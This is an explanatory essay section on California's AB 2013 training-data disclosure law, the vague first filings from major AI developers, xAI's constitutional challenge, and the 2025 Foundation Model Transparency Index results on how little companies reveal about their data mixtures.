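### California's law and voluntary disclosure

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources, the types of content and any modifications. The topics don't include each source's or language's share of the data. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "high-level"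 or provide a compliance mechanism.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published documents by the deadline, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. Another firm, Goodwin (2026), describes OpenAI's as a short summary that touches on each of the twelve topics, and Anthropic's as more structured. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first filings give broad descriptions without details about particular datasets. Readers can't work out a dataset's weight from a description that doesn't identify it.

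xAI, the developer of the Grok models, considers even this too much. It sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and compels speech, in violation of the US Constitution. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law "modest on its face". In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block it while the case continued, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. The judge found that xAI had relied on generalizations and hypotheticals. xAI appealed, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide by an AI policy organization, says a decision should come later in 2026.

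Some companies disclose more than these laws require. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure criteria for the models that were their flagships in May 2025. Five of the criteria cover the training data's size, its languages, its subject areas, whether an outside party has access to it, and whether someone else could reproduce it. On average, the companies met only 15% of these five criteria. IBM met all five, and eight companies met none, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed only the size of their data, and Writer met one criterion besides size. At least 11 of the 13 therefore gave no adequate breakdown by either language or subject.

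Knowing where data came from doesn't reveal how it was weighted. AI21 Labs met 92% of the requirements about how it acquired its data but none of those about the data's properties. The index's average overall score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but Wan and colleagues had made several criteria stricter, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The index covers only for-profit companies, which leaves out the teams behind OLMo and Apertus, who document their data much more openly.

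Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. Competition is another reason, since finding a good mixture can take hundreds of trial runs, which a rival could skip by copying the result. These arguments are stronger against disclosing a full list of sources than against disclosing a breakdown by language, which would reveal much less about how to build the model. IBM's example suggests that a company can survive disclosure, although IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may value openness more than consumers do.

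People can test how well a model handles Icelandic without seeing its training data. But they can't tell from a poor result whether a newspaper withdrew its archive, the crawler skipped it, a filter discarded it or the mixture team gave it little weight, so they don't know whom to ask for a change.
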